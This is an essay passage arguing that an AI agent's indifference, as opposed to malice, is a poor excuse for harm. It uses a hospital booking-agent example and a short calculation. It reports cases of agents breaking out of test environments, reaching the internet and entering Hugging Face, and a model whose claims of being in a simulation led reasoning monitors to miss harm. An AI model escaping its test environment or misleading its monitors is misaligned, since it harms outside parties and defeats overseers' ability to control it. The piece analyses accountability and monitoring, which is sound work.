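Even if the booking agent had no malice and had only optimised the average, the hospital could be making a poor excuse if it told the patient that there was therefore nobody to be angry with.

Indifference is a poor excuse for the system because an indifferent agent does most of the harm that a malicious one would. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a harmful option and a harmless one, and the harm is always 10. The harmful option changes the average by between 10 days worse and 10 days better, with every value equally likely. An agent with weight λ does the harm whenever that saves more than 10λ days. An indifferent agent therefore does harm in 50% of cases, a mildly malicious one with a weight of −0.1 in 55%, and one with a weight of 0.3 in 35%. Learning that an agent is indifferent rather than mildly malicious would reduce our estimate of the harm by about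 a tenth.

Real cases may not be spread so evenly. If harmful shortcuts seldom helped, an indifferent agent would be fairly safe, unlike a malicious one. But shortcuts help most in situations like OpenAI's impossible tasks and the hospital's unreachable targets. A more capable agent will also find more shortcuts.

An innocent explanation can also lead the people or software monitoring a model to miss harm. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the company's incidents. Some new monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model repeatedly said it was in a simulation, and they concluded that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic had itself relied on those statements in July.

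The excuse that a system "only optimised" is worse when a company uses it, because it leaves out who chose what to optimise, which options the system had, and who was watching. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant. OpenAI already had software for monitoring its models' reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

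OpenAI had a reason to relax some safeguards, because they can prevent a test from showing what models can do. But that doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the test. The agents' lack of malice has no bearing on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. Even where nobody foresaw what a system would do, the law has to resolve the resulting gap in responsibility, and a firm can't design its product so that the gap serves as a defence.

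Mistaking indifference for malice can also lead to the wrong repair. If the hospital counted cancelled patients as still waiting, an indifferent agent would have no reason to cancel, but a malicious one would keep cancelling. A hospital that believed its software hated patients might buy a replacement with the same target. It might also leave the target unchanged if it assumed that software that hated nobody was harmless.
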